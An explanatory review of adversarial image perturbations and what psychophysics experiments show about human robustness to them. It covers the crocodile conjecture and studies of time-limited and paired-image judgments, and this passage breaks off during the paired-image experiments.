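# Human robustness to adversarial images: what psychophysics has measured and whether it limits robustness research

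## Adversarial perturbations and how human responses to them are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation and intended to change how a system classifies it. Most research concerns photographs and the neural networks that classify them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could mislead a second network trained on different images. People usually still name the same object after the image is perturbed. Psychophysics, the branch of experimental psychology that relates physical changes in a stimulus to an observer's reports, can test how far this stability extends and whether it has exceptions. Researchers disagree about how stable human responses are, and about whether knowing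 this more precisely would help anyone build networks that resist such perturbations.

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a clean image (one with no perturbation added) of a panda and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on the scale their network used is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks unchanged, but the network, the image classifier GoogLeNet, now labelled it a gibbon (figure caption in Xu, Ma and colleagues' review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

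Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to arithmetic in high dimensions. A unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, of average magnitude m, and adds the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. If the inputs move by ε in random directions instead, the changes mostly cancel, and with weights of similar magnitude the typical shift is about εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the chosen pattern therefore shifts the output roughly 388 times as much as a random one.

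### How an attack finds the perturbation

An attack on a network is an optimisation problem. Write x for the clean image, y for its correct label, f for the network and δ for the perturbation. The loss L is the number that training drives down, and it is large when the network gives the correct label little probability. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

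Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the perturbation may have, and p says which norm measures that size. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack. It repeats one update:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_k),\, y)\big)$$

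The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel value, how the loss would change if that value changed slightly. The attacker takes a step of size η along the gradient and then projects, pulling the perturbation back inside the budget if the step has taken it outside. To push the network towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and minimises the loss. The panda attack took one step and used only the sign of each entry in the gradient. Attacks for human experiments use many more steps. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) took between 200 and 2,000 steps per image, depending on the budget.

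These steps are not guaranteed to reach the true maximum. To check how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Experimenters can therefore estimate a network's worst case within a budget with fair confidence, but they have no comparable procedure for people.

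### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Two norms for measuring perturbation size appear throughout this literature. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn a black square of 17 by 17 pixels white (ℓ2 size about 29.4) without changing the rest of the image. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 rules that out because it limits the change in each value to about 6% of its range, but it lets the attacker change every value at once.

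Experiments with people and work on networks often use different norms for the budget, ℓ2 in one and ℓ∞ in the other, so it is useful to convert between them. If all n values in an image change by the full ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ2 size of the change is √n times that budget. For a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels, n is 150,528 and √n is about 388.

| Image | Pixel values | ℓ∞ budget | Largest possible ℓ2 size |
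|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 16/255 | 24.3 |

The top row is the usual setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which includes a small test on people. The 4/255 row is a common setting for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs used in most of the human experiments. The ℓ2 sizes are upper limits, because a perturbation that leaves some pixels unchanged, or is cut off at pure black or white, has a smaller ℓ2 size.

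The table also shows why an ℓ2 figure means little without the image size. A budget of 8/255 permits the same change per pixel at both sizes, but the largest ℓ2 distance it allows is seven times greater in the larger image. An ℓ2 budget of 3 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image comes to about 2/255 per value, and a budget of 30 comes to about 20/255. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. The greatest possible distance, between an all-black and an all-white image of this size, is 388.

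### Robust networks, and attacks from outside

A standard network has seen only clean images in training. A robust network has trained on adversarially perturbed images, so that its answers stay stable within a budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote the procedure as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

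The inner maximum is the attack above. The outer minimum adjusts the network's parameters θ so that even the attacked images get the right label. In practice, the trainer uses the current network to attack each batch of images, then updates the network on the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that with a ten-step attack, one round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

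Robustness is a matter of degree. Swin-L, one of the robust ImageNet classifiers in Reznik, Sipper and colleagues' *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), labels 79.7% of clean test images correctly, and 62.3% under a strong suite of attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness outside the training budget. The budget used to train a network is also easy to confuse with the one that limits the perturbations people see in experiments. Gaziv and colleagues trained one of their networks at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and then used it to design perturbations of up to 50.

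In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute gradients through the target system. A perturbation transfers if it was designed on one system and also affects another, though transferred perturbations are generally weaker. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against perturbations from other networks, so the transfer test alone would have overestimated its robustness by 18 percentage points.

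Nobody can compute gradients through a person, so every test of human robustness is a transfer test, in which an experimenter uses a network's gradients to design a perturbation and then shows people the result. The network is called the guide model. In principle, the experimenter could do without it and search by trial and error, using the observer's own answers. Reznik and colleagues used a gradient-free search of that kind on networks, adjusting only 130 numbers that steer an image generator, with up to 11,000 candidate images per run. Their human participants completed about 200 trials in 20 minutes. At that pace, a run of 11,000 images would take a person about 18 hours, and the person would give only a choice between labels, whereas the network gave exact probabilities.

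Because the perturbations depend on a guide, a change in people's reports is easier to interpret than no change. A change shows that people are sensitive to the perturbation. If their reports stay the same, human vision may be stable there, or the guide may have chosen a direction that human vision is not sensitive to. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare people's responses to transferred perturbations with a network's responses to attacks on itself. Gaziv and colleagues therefore also showed the images to a surrogate, a second network of the guide's type that they had trained separately from a different random start.

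### Turning answers into measurements

In a forced-choice task, the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers on every trial. Gaziv and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds, followed it with a blank screen, and then offered nine buttons, from "dog" to "insect", in shuffled positions. Reznik and colleagues offered two labels and no time limit. Chance level, the expected score from blind guessing, is about 11% with nine options and 50% with two. The options also shape the answers, because a person who notices something odd about a dog's fur must still press a button, and "dog" is the natural choice.

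In these tasks, participants report what an image shows. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) instead tested whether participants could tell that an image had been altered. They saw bird photographs, either clean or with perturbations from 1/255 to 8/255, and judged whether each one was perturbed. An observer can easily spot the noise and still name the bird, so detection results don't directly show which perturbations change the category an observer reports.

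To summarise how responses change with the size of a perturbation, psychophysicists fit a psychometric function, the curve relating the strength of a stimulus change to the probability of a given response. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the usual form:

$$\psi(s) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,F(s)$$

Here s is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor γ is the chance level, which in forced-choice tasks is one divided by the number of options. λ lowers the ceiling to allow for lapses, trials on which the observer blinks or loses attention and answers without regard to the stimulus. A threshold is the stimulus strength at a chosen point on the curve, often where F reaches one half.

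Even a single lapse can badly distort a fit. In Wichmann and Hill's example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials and makes one careless error, on the last trial, at a strength where the right answer is obvious. If the fit assumes no lapses, that error cuts the estimated slope of the curve from 1.045 to 0.560. If λ can take a small positive value, the estimated slope is 1.062, close to the estimate without the error.

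Online experiments need to correct for careless answers because nobody watches the participants. If a person answers at random on a fraction ℓ of trials with K options, the observed rate p for any answer mixes the true rate with guesses, and the true rate is (p − ℓ/K)/(1 − ℓ). With nine options and lapses on a tenth of trials, an observed 60% becomes about 65%. Gaziv and colleagues estimated each person's lapse rate from ten trials per session that showed only a blue circle or triangle. Ten trials are few for this purpose, since one slip changes a single session's estimate by about 10 percentage points. Reznik and colleagues instead excluded careless participants, 4 out of 64, whom they identified using obvious test images, repeated trials, very fast answers and long runs of identical answers.

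The disagreement that remains after these corrections is real, and it limits how well any model can predict people's answers. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given that disagreement. Reznik and colleagues had ten judgements for every image and used them to make a lower and an upper estimate of the ceiling. The lower estimate predicts each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. The upper estimate uses the majority of all ten, which slightly inflates the score because it includes the answer being predicted. If seven people say "lion" and three say "race car", both estimates are 70%. If the group splits five to five, the lower estimate is zero, because removing any one person leaves a majority for the opposite answer, while the upper estimate is 50%. Over the whole set of images the estimates were 85.9% and 88.1%, so a model that matched 80% of individual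 answers would be only about 6 to 8 percentage points below the ceiling.

The human experiments measure averages over many images better than responses to a single image, because each image gets few answers. With ten answers to one image and two options, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues required answers from only two different people per image. Pooled over many images, such data can be used to estimate well how often people abandon the original category at each perturbation budget, but not to locate precisely where the change happens for one particular image.

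### The geometry of human robustness

That last quantity is the one needed for a map of human robustness. Let c(x) be the category people most often choose for image x, and let u be a direction in the space of images, a pattern of pixel changes scaled to an ℓ2 size of 1. The distance to a change of category along u is

$$t(x,u) = \min\{\,t > 0 : c(x+tu) \neq c(x)\,\}$$

If no valid image along that line changes the majority answer, the distance is infinite. The points where the preferred category changes make up the category boundary. The geometry of human robustness is the whole collection of these distances: how far, and in which directions, an image must change before people's category reports change. Its most quoted summary would be the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction,

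$$r(x) = \min_{\|u\|_2 = 1} t(x,u)$$

The definitions follow those that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) gave for networks in *Robustness of classifiers*, with a crowd of observers in place of the classifier. A network gives one answer per image, whereas c(x) depends on who takes part, how long they look and which options they have. Most observers may also stop choosing the original category without the image crossing the boundary. In a nine-way task, the original category can get 40% of the answers and still be the most common, with the other 60% spread across the other categories.

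The distance t(x,u) can be much larger than r(x). Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for a classifier whose boundary is flat or only gently curved, t(x,u) in a random direction u is about √n times r(x), up to a constant factor. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is about 388, so a network whose nearest boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 would typically withstand random noise with an ℓ2 norm of about 39. If the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace containing just 1% of the dimensions, the distance to the boundary falls to about ten times r(x).

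Gaziv and colleagues estimate that human object perception withstands random perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of about 30. If human boundaries were as gently curved as the theorem requires, which nobody has established, this result would show little more than that the nearest boundary is at least roughly 0.08 away. Tests with guide models are more informative because their directions are not random, but they still measure t(x,u) only along the directions researchers chose to try. Any direction in which people change their answer puts an upper limit on r(x), but failed directions, however many, cannot establish a lower limit without a further assumption about the shape of the boundary.

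*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI systems safer, lists estimating the geometry of adversarial robustness in humans through large-scale online psychophysics as an opportunity. Mineault and colleagues call a better understanding of this geometry "an important bottleneck" to improving adversarial robustness, citing Bartoldson and colleagues. In the notation above, the question is whether a lack of human measurements of t(x,u) and r(x) is holding back the development of robust networks.

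## The view that people have no adversarial examples

Perhaps no small perturbation can move an easily recognised photograph across the nearest human category boundary, and so none will change what people report seeing. Much of the literature assumes this, as Reznik and colleagues do when they introduce their experiment. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argued for the view explicitly in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* and stated it in a form that an experiment could refute.

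### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos use the same definition of susceptibility for people that researchers use for networks. An observer is susceptible to targeted adversarial examples if, for any image the observer classifies correctly and any wrong category chosen in advance, an attacker can find a perturbation within the budget that makes the observer choose that category. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which lets each pixel change by at most 1% of the range of pixel values, they made a standard network (ResNet-50) classify a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, using a different perturbation for each. They believe that no perturbation within this budget would make a person answer "crocodile", and they call this the crocodile conjecture. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows.

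The budget is small. An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 2. In a 224 × 224 colour image, the largest perturbation within this budget has an ℓ2 size of about 3.9.

Wichmann and Geirhos exclude several other kinds of image that people get wrong and that researchers have called "adversarial". Hard images are unmodified photographs that people tend to misidentify. Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, support more than one answer before any modification. Visual illusions depend on a particular arrangement of shapes or viewing angle, whereas an attack on a standard network works from almost any starting image.

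The conjecture would be false if it included ambiguous images. Any observer who uses more than one category has a boundary between them, and a minute change can move an image right beside that boundary into another category. If someone blends a photograph of a dog gradually into one of a cat, people's majority answer has to switch at some step, however small the steps are. The interesting claim is that easily recognised images all lie well away from these boundaries.

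In their heading, Wichmann and Geirhos deny that humans suffer from adversarial examples at all, but in their closing version of that claim they deny only that a tiny perturbation can turn any image into any category. Finding a few clear photographs that a 1% perturbation could push into one particular wrong category would contradict the heading but not the closing version.

Wichmann and Geirhos's main positive argument is that people recognise objects by shape, and a tiny perturbation cannot significantly alter an object's outline. They conclude that such a perturbation cannot change the category people see. In earlier work, Geirhos and other colleagues made images that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and showed each image for 200 milliseconds. People classified nearly all of them by shape, while networks trained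 on ImageNet classified by texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the network.

The outline in the image may be intact, but the visual system still has to recover it from the pattern of light, and the argument holds only if this recovery is stable under the worst possible 1% change. The cat-and-elephant images can't test that, because they show only which cue people follow when two clearly visible cues conflict. Networks offer one way to test whether a preference for shape is enough. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos, 2023) reports that some recent networks favour shape about as much as people do. If a standard network of that kind still misclassified the bananas after a 1% perturbation, a preference for shape would not be enough to explain human stability.

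### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether the images that networks misclassify are really meaningless to people. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the machine's label. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments, 200 for each of the first seven and 400 for the last. After exclusions, between 161 and 195 people remained in each of the first seven experiments and 368 in the last.

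Five of the experiments used fooling images, which are patterns in which people see no obvious object but which a network confidently assigns to a category. The others used perturbed handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces. Zhou and Firestone reported how many participants, and how many images, showed above-chance agreement with the network. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data.

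| Images and task | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
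| Images like television static: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits: nine digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch: two labels | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects: two labels | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two scoring methods give very different impressions, especially in the two experiments with 48 labels. A participant who guesses at random there will match the network about once in 48 trials. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 26% of blindfolded participants would get two or more matches by luck and 37% would get exactly one, so this rule would give 45% agreement. None of the 335 real participants in these two experiments matched the network on half the images.

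Still, 10% is about five times the chance rate, so people saw some connection between the images and the labels. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few images looked like their labels, such as one labelled "chainlink fence". Agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance. Many of the rest had a colour or a curve that fitted the network's label and several others, so participants could rule out some options and guess among those left.

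To test this explanation, Dujmović and colleagues first changed the answer options. They showed 200 people ten of the fooling images and had them choose between the network's label and three alternatives. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. Chance was 25%. For example, one image contained a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing among 1,000 labels.

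The choice of image mattered as much. The original collection held five fooling images for each category, and the network was equally confident about all of them. People agreed with the network well above chance on the images that other participants had rated most typical of the category, and below chance on those rated least typical. Agreement also depended on the method of attack. With ten options, people agreed with the network on about 26% of images designed for a network trained on ImageNet, but only about 10%, the chance rate, of those designed for one trained on handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues then generated static-like images for two ImageNet networks, and none produced agreement significantly above chance.

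These low figures depend on design choices as much as the high ones do. Dujmović and colleagues chose the similar labels by their own judgement and looked for the least typical images, so 28.5% is no better than 74% as an estimate of a general rate of agreement. But their objection to the original interpretation holds, because someone who had recognised a volcano would still choose "volcano" when "table lamp" was also on the list.

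Zhou and Firestone had also proposed a "knowable noise" conjecture, which says that people will tend to find that an adversarial image resembles its target category if the noise is visible, the attack works across systems and transformations, and the attacked system recognises objects about as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested part of this with 20 images that had misled at least nine out of ten networks. People again did better than chance when the alternative labels were random and worse than chance when they were similar, so any resemblance was too loose to pick out the category.

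Even if participants had guessed the network's label every time, this would not show that people have adversarial examples. In the experiment with perturbed digits, participants could not choose the original digit. For a photograph of a subway train with a noise patch, the only two options were "milk can", which was the network's label, and a label taken from another picture. A participant who saw only a train with a smudge in the corner still had to choose one of these, and could pick the network's label by noticing that the smudge looked a little like a milk can. To show that the perturbation had changed the category people see, the experimenters would have had to offer "train" as an option and find that people stopped choosing it.

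Zhou and Firestone draw much the same distinction, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. They also doubt that people could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda, even in a forced choice. Their results are therefore compatible with the crocodile conjecture, and Wichmann and Geirhos treat them that way.

The two teams disagree more sharply about why people are unaffected by panda-style noise. Zhou and Firestone suggest that eyes and monitors may be unable to resolve such small changes, in which case human stability would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many attacks on networks, such as changing an object's colour or turning it to an odd angle, are plainly visible and still don't mislead people. That is a good reply for adversarial images in general, but it doesn't cover a change of two steps in 255. If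 the early visual system filters out most of a perturbation that small, the crocodile conjecture could be true and still provide little support for Wichmann and Geirhos's inference that people and networks process objects differently.

### What happens in the brain

A perturbation might affect the visual system without changing anyone's answer. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, looked for such an effect with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. Fourteen people viewed 48 images of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each. Each image had a clean version, two versions perturbed to make the network VGG19 classify it as a gibbon, and one version with random noise. One of the attacks could change pixel values by up to 48 steps out of 255, about 19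 times the limit in the crocodile conjecture. Participants pressed a button whenever an image belonged to the same broad class, animate or inanimate, as the one before. Accuracy was 97.5% for clean images, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise, and neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly between versions.

However, the task was coarse. The target, a gibbon, is animate, and so were half the images, so a perturbation that made an animal's face look like a gibbon's would not have changed the correct response. Only the 24 inanimate images could have revealed a change towards the target, and only if the change was drastic.

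Han and colleagues measured how much the responses to each pair of images differed, then compared the resulting tables of differences for each brain area and each layer of the network. In several visual areas, the human table for attacked images had a small but significant resemblance to the network's table for clean images, while the human tables for clean and randomly noisy images did not. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas register adversarial noise and that a later stage corrects for it. The correlations are weak evidence for this explanation. If the brain and the network represent objects alike, the resemblance should be strongest for clean images, but it was not significant for them.

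In an earlier fMRI study, *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three people, one of them an author, as they viewed 40 photographs, perturbed versions of them, and noise-like images that the network AlexNet assigned to the same categories as the photographs. In every visual area they examined, responses to the perturbed photographs resembled responses to the originals much more closely than responses to the noise images did. This resemblance evidently isn't enough to explain why people's answers are stable, because AlexNet's internal responses followed a similar pattern. In every layer before the output, the perturbed photographs were at least as close to the originals as the noise images were, yet AlexNet misclassified the perturbed photographs.

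### What would refute the conjecture

The behavioural evidence for the conjecture consists largely of failed attacks, and a failed attack is weak evidence about the other perturbations within the budget. Wichmann and Geirhos similarly argue in their review that a network's failure to learn a task has limited implications, because a different network might have succeeded. Dujmović and colleagues add that adversarial images often fail to transfer even between networks, and nobody concludes from this that the networks work in fundamentally different ways.

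The effect of perturbations on people depends heavily on the guide model. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from standard networks barely affected people's answers, while those from robust networks changed most of them, though at a larger budget than the conjecture allows. Testing with standard networks alone would have greatly overestimated human stability at that budget.

A single adversarial image that worked on people would refute this view, and Wichmann and Geirhos say they would love to be proven wrong. They ask for a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the image at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. They don't specify how many people must answer "crocodile", but their definition requires the observer's classification to change. For a group, that would naturally mean that a majority answers "crocodile" when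 nearly everyone calls the clean image a banana. A small experiment could be enough to show this. If 35 out of 50 people answered "crocodile", luck would be a poor explanation, because an evenly split population would produce a majority that large in only about one in 300 experiments.

No published result comes close to meeting these conditions:

- Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, shifted people's answers, but with flashes of 63 to 71 milliseconds, related categories such as dog and cat, and a baseline accuracy of only about 75%.
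- Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle perturbations influence human choices, which is a weaker effect than replacing one category with another.
- Bartoldson and colleagues report that common attacks do mislead people, but they used tiny images and a budget of 8/255, about three times too large.
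- The perturbations with which Gaziv and colleagues changed most answers had an ℓ2 size of 30. On their 224 × 224 images, this requires at least one pixel value to change by nearly eight times the permitted amount.

Wichmann and Geirhos's commentary with Kornblith, published at the end of 2023, still lists adversarial susceptibility among the differences between networks and people, but it doesn't mention the conjecture or any of these experiments. It describes all such differences as a "snapshot in time", which future networks may overcome. Robust networks have already partly done so at the conjecture's own budget. The robust classifier Swin-L still labels most test images correctly under strong attack at 4/255, more than one and a half times the budget used for the bananas. So for most photographs, resisting a 1% perturbation no longer distinguishes people from the best networks. Any human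 advantage would have to lie in the remaining images or at larger budgets.

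## The view that people are weakly swayed by the perturbations that fool networks

If a photograph of bananas is perturbed so that a network classifies it as a crocodile, a person who calls it a banana may still be swayed slightly toward "crocodile". A naming task with an obvious right answer will miss that effect, because everyone gives the right answer anyway. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) argues for more sensitive comparisons of human and machine perception, and uses adversarial misclassification as its case study because no other reported difference between people and machines is as striking.

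A second view of human robustness is that perturbations that fool networks push human judgments in the same direction, but too weakly to change the category people report under ordinary viewing. The main evidence comes from two related studies by overlapping teams, both based mainly at Google.

### Brief flashes and two buttons

For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation on ten networks at once. Earlier work had found that an attack that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth, and they hoped that a person might behave like the sixth. The attack raised the probability of a target category y under the combined prediction

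$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid x)\Big)$$

where P_k is the prediction of network k. Because the formula averages logarithms, one network that gives the target a tiny probability drags the whole score down, so an attack can't succeed by exploiting the quirks of a few networks. What the networks have in common may also be easier for people to recognise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that combining perturbations from several networks brings out features that people can identify, some masking parts of the original object and others forming parts of a new one.

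The team placed a simulated retina in front of each network. This layer blurs an image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when someone looks at the centre. They based the amount of blur on measurements of macaque vision and the participants' distance from the screen. This kept the attack from relying on fine detail that a person could not see.

Thirty-eight people each completed between 140 and 950 trials. An image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then ten patterns of high-contrast noise, each lasting 20 milliseconds, interrupted further processing of it. The participant pressed one of two buttons to choose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, with the same pair used throughout a session.

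On most trials, one of the buttons was correct, and the image was one of three kinds: a clean photograph, a photograph perturbed towards the wrong option, or a photograph with that perturbation turned upside down. The ℓ∞ budget was 32 on the 0–255 scale, about an eighth of the range. Flipping a perturbation preserves its size and general texture but breaks its alignment with the photograph, which makes it much less effective against networks. On two networks that the team had kept out of the ensemble, the upright perturbations succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases and the flipped ones in at most 1.5%.

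People also made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues put the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. They present the same data as their Experiment 1, so that experiment is not an independent replication. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person judging one pair of categories.

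The flipped control does not rule out the possibility that the upright perturbation raised errors just by hiding part of the image. It might cover a dog's muzzle, the part that best distinguishes it from a cat, while the flipped version covers the background. A fourth kind of trial gives better evidence that the perturbation pushed people in a particular direction, because neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" or towards "cat", and have to choose between those two answers. Hiding part of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer "dog", yet people chose the targeted animal or vegetable significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The perturbation budget on these trials was slightly larger, at 40.

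### Why limiting viewing time exposes small effects

Suppose that the evidence an observer gets for the correct option varies from trial to trial, with a mean of m and a standard deviation of 1, and that the observer answers correctly whenever it is above zero. Accuracy is then Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A perturbation that lowers the mean by b reduces accuracy by

$$\Phi(m) - \Phi(m-b)$$

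If accuracy on clean images is 75%, roughly the level in this experiment, a b of 0.2 lowers it by about 7 percentage points. If accuracy is 99.5%, the same b lowers it by about 0.4 points, which would be very hard to detect. Showing images only briefly moves people from the flat top of the curve to a steeper part, where a small effect produces a measurable number of errors.

On this account, the time limit makes the effect easier to measure without making people more susceptible. Elsayed and colleagues also had a biological reason for limiting viewing time. A flash followed by a mask leaves little time for feedback within the visual system, so the brain should work more like the networks in the ensemble, which pass signals in one direction only. They suggested that feedback may protect people who have longer to look, and that network designers could learn from it. But they also allowed that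 people with unlimited time might remain highly vulnerable, though only to perturbations that one-directional networks cannot be used to generate.

The original evidence that extra time protects people was weak. It came from the team's own inspection of the images and from an email survey in which 13 participants looked longer at a spider that many people had mistaken for a snake. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time on the dogs and cats, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. This 4.6-point gap is within the range estimated for brief flashes. The comparison is rough, because these participants worked online and saw only one of the three pairs of categories, but it gives no sign that the effect disappears with time. Given this gap, Veerabadran and colleagues caution that the perturbations may have hidden useful parts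 of the animals, which may also explain some of the original effect.

### Comparing two versions of one photograph

The later experiments look for small effects without flashes or large perturbations. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. If the photograph showed an omelette, both versions showed the same omelette, so the obvious content didn't favor either version. The pair stayed on the screen until the participant chose. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0–255 scale, which for a 256 × 256 image limits their ℓ2 size to 3.5, 7, 14 or 28, respectively.

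Each of the three experiments has a weakness that another one covers. In the table, "cat" and "truck" stand for the various categories.

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 389 | 396 | 389 |
| Photograph | A cat | Something else | Something else |
| First version | Perturbed to be more cat-like | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "cat" |
| Second version | Perturbed to be less cat-like | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | Perturbed towards "truck" |
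| Question | Which is more cat-like? | Which is more cat-like? | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? |
| What it rules out | Confusion over a strange question | Differences in the size or texture of the perturbations | A preference for one image whatever the question |
| Remaining weakness | One version may just look sharper | One version may look more distorted | The question seems nonsensical |

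In a further control experiment, people found the unmirrored images in Experiment 3 more distorted, but this did not explain their choices.

Experiment 4 is the strongest of the three because participants answered two different questions about the same pair of images, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". If people pick the cat-perturbed image with probability p whatever the question, perhaps because it is crisper or less distorted, they agree with the perturbation with probability p when asked about cats and 1 − p when asked about trucks. Their average agreement is then exactly 50%, so an average reliably above 50% means that the answer depends on both the image and the question.

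Other researchers use similar reversals to separate what people see from how they prefer to answer. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined point on its right or, on other trials, on its left. If the pattern looks rotated to someone, the measured rotation is the same in both cases, but if they just prefer to answer "up", it changes direction when the point changes sides. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 had a bias in how they answered, so preferences for particular answers are common enough to need a control. *The length of a piece of string* applies the same test to judgments of length by asking which line is larger and then which is smaller.

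In all three experiments, people's choices matched the perturbation more often than chance. Averaged over the four budgets, the match rate exceeded 50% by 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and by 5 to 7 points in each of the other two. The effect grew with the budget and was already reliable at a budget of 2.

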